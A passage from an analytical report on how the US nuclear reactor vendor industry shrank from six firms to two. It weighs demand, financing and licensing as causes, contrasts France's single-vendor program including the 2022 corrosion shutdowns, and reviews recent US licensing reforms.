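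### From six vendors to two

Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) each started up its first commercial plant in 1960. Utilities found these reactors too expensive, and orders had stopped by 1962. In December 1963, GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt of capacity, which made it cheaper than a coal plant there. This was a turnkey contract, in which the vendor designed, built and licensed the plant for a fixed price and handed it over ready to run.

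Montgomery and Quirk count 13 turnkey plants between December 1962 and mid-1966. Two smaller vendors, General Atomic and Allis-Chalmers, offered similar terms. The plants cost their builders far more than the utilities paid, and in June 1966 GE stopped offering fixed prices for complete plants in the United States.

Licensing was at most part of the reason for these losses. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most cost increases before 1970 to suppliers, builders and the AEC itself having more work than they could handle. The number of plants waiting for a construction permit rose from 4 at the end of 1965 to 26 two years later. The low prices probably discouraged small vendors more than the AEC did, since newcomers had to compete with prices at which even GE lost money.

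The table covers the vendors up to the present. The unit counts are totals from OTA's list of water-cooled reactors under construction or on order in spring 1981. Most of the information on later sales comes from Thomas's *Corporate Policies of the Nuclear Vendors* (2019).

| Vendor | Units in progress, 1981 | What became of the reactor business |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 40 | Britain's state-owned BNFL bought it in 1999 for $1.1 billion; Toshiba bought 77 percent of the enlarged group in 2006 for $4.16 billion; it went bankrupt in 2017, and the Canadian firm Brookfield bought it |
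| General Electric | 35 | GE moved it into joint ventures with Hitachi after 2006 |
| Combustion Engineering | 21 | It became part of the Swiss-Swedish group ABB; BNFL then bought ABB's nuclear business for $485 million and combined it with Westinghouse |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 11 | It sold no more large reactors; the French vendor Framatome took over its reactor services |
| General Atomic | none | It lost its large orders in 1974 and 1975 |
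| Allis-Chalmers | none | It left before the boom of the early 1970s |

General Atomic came closest to being a firm that wanted to sell reactors but was shut out by the market. It had sold large gas-cooled reactors, a different technology from its rivals', for sites at Vidal in California, Fulton in Pennsylvania, Summit in Delaware and St. Rosalie in Louisiana. The buyers cancelled all eight units in 1974 and 1975, years before Three Mile Island, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

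The other four vendors lasted longer than their order books would suggest. When OTA interviewed the industry, no utility had ordered a reactor for about five years, and OTA called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". The vendors earned their income from refueling, repairs, changes to existing plants and government work. They had closed or consolidated so many factories that, by one estimate, the country's capacity to supply new plants had fallen by two-thirds. The number of vendors therefore understates how far the industry had shrunk by the mid-1980s. That number fell from four to two later, mainly through takeovers.

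One of those takeovers may now be keeping a competitor out. South Korea's state-owned Kepco developed a reactor from a Combustion Engineering design that Westinghouse now owns, and the NRC certified the Korean version in 2019. Westinghouse sued in 2022 to stop Kepco from exporting it without permission, and the two companies settled in January 2025. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, relying on Canary Media's conversations with industry sources, reported in 2026 that the settlement bars Kepco from developing the reactor in the United States. If so, a private contract is keeping out a vendor that has a certified design and a record of building it.

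### How many vendors a market can support

In a simple model of competition, costly licensing can leave the same number of vendors as weak demand. Suppose N identical vendors sell a total of Q units of the same reactor at a price of a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody buys and b is the amount by which each extra sale lowers the price. Each reactor costs c to supply, and each vendor also pays a fixed cost F to develop a design and keep it acceptable to the regulator.

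A vendor chooses its own sales, q, and takes its rivals' sales as given. Its profit is

(a − bQ − c)q − F

One more sale earns the vendor the margin, a − bQ − c, but lowers the price of all its reactors, which costs it bq. It stops selling more when the two are equal. Since Q = Nq, this gives

q = (a − c) / (b(N + 1))

The margin on each reactor is then bq, so each vendor earns bq², or (a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²), before it pays the fixed cost. New vendors enter until these earnings only just cover F. Setting the two equal and taking the square root gives the free-entry condition:

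N + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

Suppose (a − c)/√b is 60. If F is 100, N + 1 is 60/√100 = 6, so the market supports five vendors. If new rules raise F to 400, N + 1 falls to 60/√400 = 3, and the market supports two. If F instead stays at 100 and a − c halves, N + 1 is 30/√100 = 3, which also leaves two vendors.

Total sales fall by 20 percent when F quadruples but by 60 percent when a − c halves. American reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, which looks far more like the second case.

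Regulation could still be responsible, because licensing also raised the cost of each plant. Suppose b is 1, a is 100 and c is 40, so that a − c is 60. If utilities expect to need less electricity and a falls to 70, a − c halves to 30. If new rules instead add 30 to the cost of every plant, c rises to 70 and a − c again halves to 30. The effect on sales is the same in both cases, and two vendors remain. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence on why utilities stopped buying and why plants became expensive.

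### Why utilities stopped buying

The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, counted 251 reactor orders and 100 cancellations by the end of 1982.

| Period | Units ordered | Units cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

This decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities had cancelled 52 units before 1979, and they placed their last orders in 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) count cancellations up to 2010 and find that 40 percent came before the accident. They argue that the industry already had serious economic problems.

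Most of the units cancelled before 1979 were also at an early stage of licensing. Of the 52, utilities had not yet applied for a construction permit for 26, and only six had a permit or a limited authorization to begin work. A utility might still have cancelled because it expected trouble later, but it had not been through a long review.

Expected growth in electricity demand fell steeply. Until 1972, regional forecasts showed peak demand growing about 7 percent a year or more, enough to double in roughly ten years. Oil prices jumped in 1973, electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. By the early 1980s, utilities expected growth of only 1.8 to 4.2 percent a year, depending on the region. At 3 percent, demand rises by about a third in ten years, so a utility that had planned for a doubling could drop many of its projects. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980),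 a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put slower demand growth first among five causes, ahead of financing trouble and a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system.

The Energy Information Administration examined the reasons for each cancellation, using rulings by state utility commissions or asking the utilities directly. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the 100 cancellations, difficulty raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37. Utilities never cited regulation as the only reason. These figures overlap and don't measure how much each reason mattered.

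States also stopped six units by refusing certificates of "convenience and necessity", often because forecast demand did not justify another plant. This was a real need test, but it applied to power plants, so it could hurt reactor vendors without any official considering how many vendors there should be.

The best evidence that slower growth in demand was not the only cause of nuclear cancellations comes from coal, oil and gas plants. Slower growth reduced the need for these too, yet utilities cancelled only 39 of them between 1972 and 1982, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled nuclear units. Licensing may explain the difference, but so may the higher cost and longer construction time of nuclear plants, which made them a poor choice for a company short of cash.

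High interest rates also made slow construction more expensive. Suppose a builder spends $1 billion evenly over six years and pays 10 percent interest, compounded continuously. The finished plant costs $1.37 billion. If the same work takes twelve years, it costs $1.93 billion. At 5 percent, the delay adds about $200 million instead of $560 million. The $360 million difference depends on both the delay and the higher rate, so there is no single correct way to divide it between a regulator that caused the delay and the lenders who charged the higher rate.

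### How much of the cost came from regulation

Reported construction costs averaged $217 per kilowatt for plants that entered service in 1972 and $560 for those that entered service in 1976, according to AEC and successor-agency figures that Montgomery and Quirk collected. General inflation explains only part of this increase. For the years after 1970, they attributed most of it to changes that opponents of nuclear plants had won in the licensing process, including environmental reviews, stricter safety standards and antitrust reviews. They thought the data too poor for sophisticated statistics and relied on a historical account instead, so they did not estimate what percentage of the increase these changes caused.

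Later researchers had more plants to study. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated the busbar cost of electricity, which is the full cost of power as it leaves the plant, for 99 American reactors. They argued from this record that anyone who forecasts costs far from the historical median needs to justify the difference.

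In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They used overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if a plant were built in one night. They found that costs rose much less in several countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. American plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

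Nordhaus, of the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, has since used these results to blame regulation more directly. His *It's the Regulation, Stupid* describes two sudden increases, each after a major change in the rules. Plants finished after the Calvert Cliffs rules took over two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25 percent more. The increase after Three Mile Island was much larger.

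Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, strongly criticized the original study. They argued that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay, which is a large part of the total for a plant that takes ten years to build. They considered the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s irrelevant to modern plants and the French figures too low. They also objected that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit, and that the data were not public, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download. In their reading, costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every country in the study.

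The two sides agree that costs rose steeply for the American vendors and that new requirements after Three Mile Island were partly responsible. Whether costs had to rise everywhere is a separate question. The factor of 2.8 probably exaggerates the effect of the accident. Plants that were already late were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so the later group included many projects that were in trouble before the accident. Some builders also coped with the new rules. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive plants of the period cost nearly $11,000.

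In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined which parts of nuclear plants had become more expensive. Across 107 American reactors, the overnight cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even within each of the four most widely built designs, where vendors might have been expected to build more cheaply with practice. In three of those designs, the first plant was the cheapest. A vendor could therefore spread the fixed cost of its design over more plants and still have a more expensive product.

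For one Westinghouse design, they traced 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than to equipment, materials and labor for the plant itself. They cite a government cost database that attributes this to the spread of safety rules and to how companies reacted, which included constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these causes involve regulation, but the 72 percent covers indirect costs whatever their cause, and poor management can also raise them, for example by creating a need for more supervisors.

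Researchers tried to isolate the effect of safety rules on the cost of one structure, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. Direct interference from safety inspection and supervision accounted for about 30 percent of the building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017. Workers also became less productive for other reasons, such as missing tools and materials, and a redesign with thicker walls added to the cost. The researchers used their own judgment to divide the fall in productivity between safety interference and other causes. The 30 percent is not an estimate for the whole plant, because the calculation covers only the building's direct costs, which were 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

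In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) compare two whole-plant cost models of the same reactor entering service in 1987. The well-run project takes 72 months and costs $1.46 billion before interest, while the typical one takes 98 months and costs $2.53 billion. They attribute 41 percent of the difference to designers and managers, 26 percent to construction subcontractors, 22 percent to the regulator and 11 percent to equipment suppliers.

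The 22 percent attributed to the regulator depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator causes all rework that results from starting construction with an unfinished design, although a hurried utility or vendor can also cause it. In the other direction, the comparison leaves out compliance spending common to both projects, since the well-run plant also had to satisfy the NRC. The model also assumes 4 percent interest, far below what utilities paid in the 1980s, so it understates the cost of delays.

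Costs also depended heavily on the buyer. One government study found that overnight costs were 35 percent lower where the utility managed construction itself instead of hiring a firm. Many utilities had little reason to economize, because state regulators usually let them recover a plant's cost from their customers.

The evidence suggests that licensing made American reactors considerably more expensive from the early 1970s, which helped to shrink the market for every vendor. It does not support the claim that licensing alone cut the number of vendors from six to two. Vendors had already lost money on turnkey contracts, and the collapse in orders after 1974 is better explained by the fall in expected demand and the shortage of money than by any single rule. Regulation seems to have mattered most in the following years, when it raised the cost of finishing plants that utilities had already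 ordered and discouraged them from ordering more.

### Whether fewer vendors meant safer reactors

The decline in vendors is almost no test of whether concentration improves safety, because when a vendor stopped selling, its existing reactors kept running under the same utilities and regulator. Ownership also remained scattered. According to GAO, 64 utilities owned the country's 110 licensed plants in December 1988. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island came from Babcock & Wilcox, one of the four vendors that had outlasted the others.

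American plants became more reliable as the number of vendors fell. They produced about 50 percent of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s, 70 percent in 1991 and over 90 percent from 2002, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Output is only a rough guide to safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down will produce less. The association, which represents the industry, credits better refueling, maintenance and safety systems. After Three Mile Island, the utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each member's plants every 18 to 24 months. These were changes in how utilities ran their plants, and the utilities could have made them even with ten vendors.

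A shrinking industry can also make existing plants harder to maintain. In the early 1980s, each vendor bought parts from about 200 qualified suppliers. Several vendors told OTA that they expected two-thirds of their suppliers to disappear within three to five years, leaving many parts with a single source. Hibbs (2017) warned in *Does the U.S. Nuclear Industry Have a Future?* that the long loss of expertise in Western countries might eventually threaten the safety of the reactors they still run.

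The new rules may well have made reactors safer, though Nordhaus thinks the gain was small because even the Three Mile Island accident exposed people nearby to very little radiation. Any gain came from changes in how companies designed, built and ran the plants, and a seventh vendor would have had to follow the same rules.

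## One vendor and one buyer: the French reactor program

While American utilities were cancelling reactors, France built 58 pressurized water reactors, which came to generate almost 80 percent of its electricity. Framatome was the only vendor. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered the reactors in batches of nearly identical plants, managed their construction and ran them.

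A country could have any of these features without the others, though people tend to treat them as a single French model. One vendor could sell custom plants to fifty utilities, or one utility could buy the same design from two competing factories. Only the single vendor is a case of restricted entry, so if France built quickly because of its single buyer or its repeated designs, its record doesn't support keeping rival vendors out.

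### How the rival vendor left

In 1969 the government gave up on a French gas-cooled design and turned to American technology. Framatome had a license from Westinghouse for the pressurized water reactor, and the Compagnie générale d'électricité (CGE) had one from General Electric for the boiling-water reactor. EDF made them compete. Boulin, who later ran Framatome, recalled in *L'aventure nucléaire en France* (2000) that four people at its parent group priced the first plant, at Fessenheim, by each writing down a number and taking the average. He put the result at 242 million francs. CGE asked for 360 million.

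In 1974, after the oil shock, EDF ordered 16 reactors from Framatome, with an option on four more. A few days later it ordered two boiling-water reactors from CGE, with an option on six, because it did not want to depend on one supplier. By Boulin's account, EDF then tried to get CGE to build pressurized water reactors instead, in partnership with the French firm Babcock. General Electric threatened to cancel CGE's other licenses if it switched. CGE kept the boiling-water design but raised its price by 15 to 20 percent, and EDF refused to pay.

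A committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, gave a different reason in late 1975. It reported that the government had decided to stop investing in two technologies at once and had EDF suspend the boiling-water orders indefinitely. The committee had argued for years that the French market was too small for both. Both accounts could be true, since a price increase would have made it easier for the government to drop the boiling-water design.

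CGE agreed to leave the business on the night of August 4, 1975, and in return Framatome's group gave it concessions on turbines and generators for export plants. No licensing rule played a part. CGE was still free to build reactors, but it had lost the only French customer. When a market has only one buyer, that buyer's choice of supplier can have the same effect as limiting the number of licenses to one.

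The Sénat committee recognized that this left Framatome with "a sort of monopoly", and that Westinghouse owned 45 percent of the company. The government's remedy was to have Westinghouse sell 30 of those 45 percentage points to the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's nuclear research body.

Framatome's monopoly would normally let it charge high prices, but it faced a single buyer, EDF. According to Boulin, EDF knew Framatome's accounts and could check how it spent the money. Marcel Boiteux, who had headed EDF, added that the number of reactors EDF ordered depended on their price, because it could build oil-fired plants instead. Framatome still made large profits from the program. There were no competing bids after 1975, so it's hard to tell whether EDF overpaid.

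EDF also worried about who controlled its supplier. In the early 1980s, a merger between Framatome and CGE's subsidiary Alsthom looked possible. An EDF director warned that the merged firm would soon be tempted to set French nuclear policy itself, according to company archives that Elli (2016) used in *Adapting to a Bearish Nuclear Market*. EDF bought a stake of about 10 percent in Framatome to help prevent such capture. CGE, which had left the reactor business a decade earlier, became the largest shareholder with 40 percent.

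### Three series in six versions

EDF built its reactors in three sizes, and small design changes divided the two smaller sizes into five versions. If an engineer had a clever idea in the middle of a series, Boiteux's answer was to save it for the next series.

The build times below come from Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009). The costs are averages of the figures for pairs of reactors in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012). They are overnight costs in 2010 euros, rounded to the nearest ten.

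| Series | Version | Reactors | Average build time | Average cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 megawatts | CP0 | 6 | 63 months | €870 |
| 900 megawatts | CP1 | 18 | 65 months | €1,070 |
| 900 megawatts | CP2 | 10 | 67 months | €1,120 |
| 1,300 megawatts | P4 | 8 | 78 months | €1,280 |
| 1,300 megawatts | P'4 | 12 | 90 months | €1,220 |
| 1,450 megawatts | N4 | 4 | 126 months | €1,440 |

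The 900-megawatt reactors were based on Westinghouse plants already on order in the United States. The P4 was also a Westinghouse design, the P'4 included more French engineering, and the N4 was the first design that France presented as entirely its own.

In Grubler's comparison, French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, and American reactors took 108. The American fleet had four main vendors, dozens of utilities and several architect-engineers, the firms that design a plant and coordinate its builders. Nearly every American plant had a custom size and design. In France, EDF acted as its own architect-engineer throughout.

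Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, measured this variety by applying the HHI to reactor models under construction instead of companies. A score of 1 means that every reactor under construction is the same model. France averaged 0.47, equivalent to building about two equally common models at once, and the United States averaged 0.15, equivalent to about six or seven.

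They also found that French overnight costs rose from €920 per kilowatt at one plant that opened in 1980 to €2,200 at another in 2000. American costs rose from €600 in 1972 to €8,500 in 1989. American costs also varied widely within a single year. One reactor finished in 1986 cost about €2,000 per kilowatt and another cost €6,250.

Some of the French advantage came from overestimating demand. In 1973 an official commission forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. Because EDF was the only buyer, the error affected all of the country's reactor orders. Unlike the American utilities, EDF kept ordering reactors for years after growth in demand slowed, which gave its builders steady work and repeated practice. It then had to export the surplus electricity, promote electric heating and run many reactors below full power.

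Having one vendor also made it harder to stop building reactors. In the early 1980s, an internal government review found that France needed no new reactors to meet demand but that some orders would be desirable to keep the industry going. EDF stretched out the remaining projects, partly to preserve jobs and skills, and the slower pace probably made the reactors more expensive.

### How much French costs rose

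France kept the costs of individual reactors secret for decades, and the best data available to Grubler were EDF's annual totals for construction spending. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak during construction and then falls, and used this pattern to estimate how much capacity EDF was in effect building each year. He then divided each year's spending by that capacity to get an average cost per kilowatt.

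By this method, the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of about 3.5, from roughly 4,300 francs for the reactors of the mid-1970s to 14,500 for the N4s. Twenty-four combinations of data and assumptions gave factors between 3 and 4.2. In the journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler called this rise "negative learning by doing". But the method works poorly when few reactors are under construction, as happened after 1990, so the N4 estimate was among the least certain.

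In 2012 the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, published the cost of each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that Grubler's estimates were about right for the early reactors and much too high for the late ones. By their estimate, costs rose by a factor of 1.5 from the first pair, at Fessenheim, to the last, at Civaux.

That figure depends on the choice of endpoint. Chooz, the other N4 pair, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as Fessenheim. The N4 average in the table is 1.65 times the CP0 average. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added engineering costs obtained from EDF and found that costs had more than doubled from the cheapest early plants to Chooz. Grubler's spending data are not quite comparable, because they include interest during construction, which overnight costs leave out. The audited figures are better evidence, and they suggest that French construction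 costs rose to between one and a half times and a little over twice their early level.

Grubler's explanation for the increase may hold even though his figure does not. He blamed EDF's search for economies of scale, manufacturers' wish to use more French parts and the CEA's ambition for a national design, and thought safety improvements mattered little. All three causes weakened the commitment to repeating a design. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque gave safety more weight because reactors with better safety indicators had cost more.

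### What made repetition pay

The audited costs suggest some savings as more pairs of each later version were built. For the P4, P'4 and N4, the first pair was the most expensive, and later pairs cost on average 22, 12 and 23 percent less, respectively. The 900-megawatt reactors show no such pattern. Fessenheim, the first CP0 pair, was the cheapest of that version, and the first plant was also the cheapest in most of the common American designs.

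Statistical tests on French data alone are not very convincing. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had 29 pairs of reactors and seven variables that might explain costs, several of which changed together because later reactors were also bigger and slower to build. Using ordinary regressions, they found no significant effect of experience. When they combined the overlapping variables into a few composites and kept two, they found that each earlier reactor of the same version reduced costs by about 0.6 percent, while each earlier reactor of any kind raised them by about 1.2 percent.

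Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel had more data, with 128 French and American observations. They estimated that the second unit of a model costs 12.4 percent less than the first if the same architect-engineer builds both. They also describe the result as costs falling 0.124 percent for each 1 percent more experience, which would mean a saving of only about 8 percent when experience doubles. They found no significant saving from earlier units of the same model built by a different architect-engineer, or from other models built by the same one.

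A single buyer can help arrange that. Costs were also about 23 percent lower when the utility acted as its own architect-engineer, although utilities that chose this role may have been more competent to begin with. Having fewer models under construction saved time. Moving from the American average number of models to the French average would shorten construction by an estimated 17 percent.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a single vendor, because Framatome supplied every French reactor in the data. Japan divided its orders among several vendors, yet built reactors in 4.1 years on average, compared with 6.5 in France. Britain's reactors under construction were more alike than France's, with an average index of 0.86, but took 8.6 years. These averages are not conclusive, because the reactors differed too much, but they give little reason to think France needed a monopoly vendor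 to build quickly.

### A fault shared across the fleet

Repeating a design also repeats its defects. In late 2021, during a ten-year inspection of the N4 reactor Civaux 1, EDF found cracks near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which a metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. According to ASN, the nuclear safety authority, engineers had not expected it there because they considered the pipes' stainless steel resistant.

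EDF found similar defects in the other reactor at Civaux. It then shut both N4 reactors at Chooz as a precaution, because they had the same technology as the Civaux reactors (EDF, 2023). Inspectors also found cracks at Penly 1, a P'4 reactor. By spring 2022, 12 reactors were shut for investigation or repair: all four N4s, five of the 1,300-megawatt reactors and three of the 900-megawatt ones (World Nuclear News, *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue*). The 12 reactors made up about a quarter of the fleet's capacity.

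The corrosion shutdowns coincided with other outages. Pécout (2022) reported in Le Monde that barely 30 of the country's 56 reactors were running on the evening of April 20. Roughly half of the idle reactors must have been down for reasons other than corrosion, such as maintenance. EDF's French reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, about 82 fewer than in 2021. Corrosion was a major cause of the drop, but not the only one.

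The fault affected some reactors more than others. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* identifies the 16 newest reactors, the four N4s and twelve P'4s, as the most susceptible. Their designs departed furthest from the original Westinghouse design. Experts found no cracks at Cattenom 4, though it was one of the 16. Most of the older reactors could keep running, which gave France some of the protection that a more varied fleet would have provided.

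Using several reactor designs makes a country less likely to lose all its reactors at once, though it doesn't change the average number lost to design faults. Suppose a country has 56 reactors, and each design has an independent 2 percent chance every year of developing a fault that closes all its reactors for that year. If all 56 share one design, the country has a 2 percent chance of losing all of them. With eight designs of seven reactors each, the chance of at least one shutdown rises to 15 percent, but each fault closes only seven reactors. The expected loss is 1.12 reactors a year in both cases. A country can usually replace the output of seven reactors with imports and other plants, but not the output of 56.

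Uniformity also helps after a fault appears. After EDF found the cracks at Civaux, it knew which other reactors to check first and could apply what it learned from one repair to the next. In a fleet of custom plants, a crack in one is less informative about the others. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that the later reactors in a version tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns and breakdowns, so repetition may have improved safety even though it exposed many reactors to the same defect.

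A regulator may find it hard to close reactors that supply a large part of the country's power. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 of French regulators acting against the government bodies and companies that ran the program. The nuclear safety regulator, ASN, became an independent authority only in 2006. In the corrosion case, EDF itself decided on the shutdowns and ASN judged EDF's inspection plan appropriate, so the episode did not test whether ASN would have closed the reactors over EDF's objections.

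### Flamanville 3 and the EPR2

France's next reactor did not benefit from repetition. In December 2007 EDF started building Flamanville 3, the country's first EPR, a larger design that Framatome had developed with the German company Siemens. EDF originally expected it to cost €3.3 billion and start up in 2013. The audit court later estimated that the cost could reach €19.1 billion, including €4.2 billion in financing costs, according to Enerdata's *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)*. EDF connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024 and brought it to full power a year later.

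Framatome had survived as a company, but it had gone many years without a domestic order, and by 2009 observers were asking whether it had lost critical skills. Thomas describes how its parent company, Areva, then collapsed financially and EDF bought a majority of the reactor business in 2018. As a result, EDF no longer negotiates with an independent vendor.

France plans to return to building reactors in series, starting with six EPR2s, a revised design by EDF and Framatome. In early 2025 the audit court found that the program still had no final cost estimate or financing terms and that its profitability was unknown, according to pv magazine's *France's top audit body questions feasibility of EDF's nuclear plans* (2025). That December, EDF put the cost of the six at €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, or more than €7,000 per kilowatt, and planned to make its final investment decision by the end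 of 2026. The court had also warned that suppliers could not prepare properly while the number of plants remained uncertain. They must decide whether to hire and train people for six reactors before they know that EDF will order them.

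## Lowering the barrier: reform of US reactor licensing

American officials have been trying since 1989 to make reactors easier to license, but for most of that time almost nobody built one. The effort sped up in the 2020s, when electricity demand was growing again and politicians in both parties wanted more nuclear power. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was rewriting much of its rulebook and issued construction permits to new vendors, none of which has a commercial plant in operation yet.

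### Settling the design before construction

Part 50 of the nuclear regulations, which dates from 1956, requires a construction permit and then an operating license. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52 as an alternative. Under Part 52, a vendor can ask the NRC to certify a design once, for use at any number of sites. A utility can then apply for a combined license, covering both construction and operation, before it starts to build.

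Certification moves costs from the individual plant to the design. In the earlier model of vendor entry, it raises F, the fixed cost of an acceptable design, and lowers c, the cost of supplying each reactor. This helps a vendor that expects to sell many reactors. It helps a startup less, because the startup must pay for a review of its complete design before it has sold any reactors.

Utilities have finished only two reactors under Part 52, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024. Both had licenses and used a certified Westinghouse design, but the cost of building them still drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017.

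In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump cited the shortage of new reactors as evidence of regulatory failure. According to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order contrasts 133 reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978 with only two since. That comparison puts too much of the blame on the NRC, which can only authorize reactors that someone asks to build, and utilities stopped ordering them in 1978.

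### Rules written for water-cooled reactors

The established vendors all sold reactors cooled by ordinary water, and the AEC and NRC wrote their rules around that technology. A company with a gas-cooled or sodium-cooled design had to request an exemption from each rule that did not fit. This burden fell on newcomers, although no official seems to have intended that.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write an optional set of rules suitable for any type of reactor. It also capped annual fees for operating reactors (Electricity Forum, *US nuclear innovation act becomes law*). Under the act, the NRC now tracks its reviews against published milestones.

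The result was Part 53, which the NRC announced in March 2026, almost two years early (NRC, 2026). According to Greenwald (2026), in *The Urgency of NRC Reform*, an early staff draft had gone so badly that the commissioners ordered major changes in 2024. Greenwald heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that wants faster licensing and a strong regulator.

Part 53 leaves developers more freedom over how they meet a safety goal. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives several examples:

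- A developer can use "functional containment", meaning that it shows that several barriers together, such as coatings on the fuel, hold in radioactive material. It does not have to build the conventional containment structure.
- It can propose a number of operators that suits its reactor.
- It can apply before it has fully committed financing, and prove later that it has the money. This should help startups most.
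- It can load fuel at a factory and ship the reactor to its site.
- It can argue for a site in a more densely populated area, though the NRC still prefers remote ones.

Part 53 still has a numerical safety limit. In the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours.

Congress tried to reduce the cost of the review itself in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act provides for lower fees, incentives to help the NRC hire staff, and prizes that cover licensing costs for the first companies to use a new technology. In October 2025 the NRC cut its hourly rates for advanced-reactor applicants by more than half, Greenwald reports. ("Advanced" is a loose term for small reactors and those that don't use ordinary water as a coolant.)

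In the earlier model, the market could support two vendors at a fixed cost of 400 and three at 200. But if NRC fees were a tenth of the fixed cost, halving the fees would only reduce it to 380, and the market would still support two. Most of a vendor's fixed cost probably goes to its own engineers, tests and analyses, so it depends more on the NRC's requirements than on its fees.

### Deadlines from the White House

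Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing plants running within 12. To enforce the deadlines, he told it to cap the total hourly fees it recovers from an applicant. The NRC used to collect more fees when a review took longer, but under a cap it cannot bill for the extra hours.

The NRC immediately adopted 18-month milestones, but they cover only the time until its staff finish the safety evaluation. The NRC's *Generic Schedules* acknowledges that the order refers to the final decision, which can come later, and that the milestones will need to change again.

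The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to revise its regulations. The agency normally completes three to six rules a year and spends five to seven years on each. By May 2026 it had 33 rules in progress. The table shows what had changed at each step of an application by early December. Planned dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

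| Step | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the review | Hourly rates for advanced reactors are less than half what they were | In force since October 2025 |
| Meeting technical rules | Part 53 is available for any type of reactor | In force since April 2026 |
| Showing that a design works | Applicants may rely on an earlier authorization by the Energy or War Department | Final rule, October 2026 |
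| Outside expert review | The advisory committee concentrates on novel safety issues | Due to take effect in February 2027 |
| Hearings that the law requires | The NRC has more flexibility in how it holds them | In force since May 2026 |
| Hearings that opponents request | They run alongside the staff's technical review | Final rule, October 2026 |
| Licensing very small reactors | Part 57 offers a simpler process | Final rule planned for January 2027 |
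| Starting work on the site | Some work can begin once the NRC accepts an application for review | Final rule planned for February 2027 |

The Energy and War Departments can authorize demonstration reactors themselves. Trump wanted the NRC to look only at new risks when a developer later sought a commercial license for the same design. The NRC's final rule is more cautious. It requires applicants to explain how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations and to address any change in the design, site or hazards. The NRC described the rule as its first major change to reactor regulations under Trump's order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule came 17 months after he signed the order.

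Changes to hearings could save more time. Opponents can contest an application, and these cases often took years because hearings did not start until the NRC staff had finished their review. Hearings will now start as soon as the NRC admits an objection (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The NRC aims to finish most contested cases in about a year.

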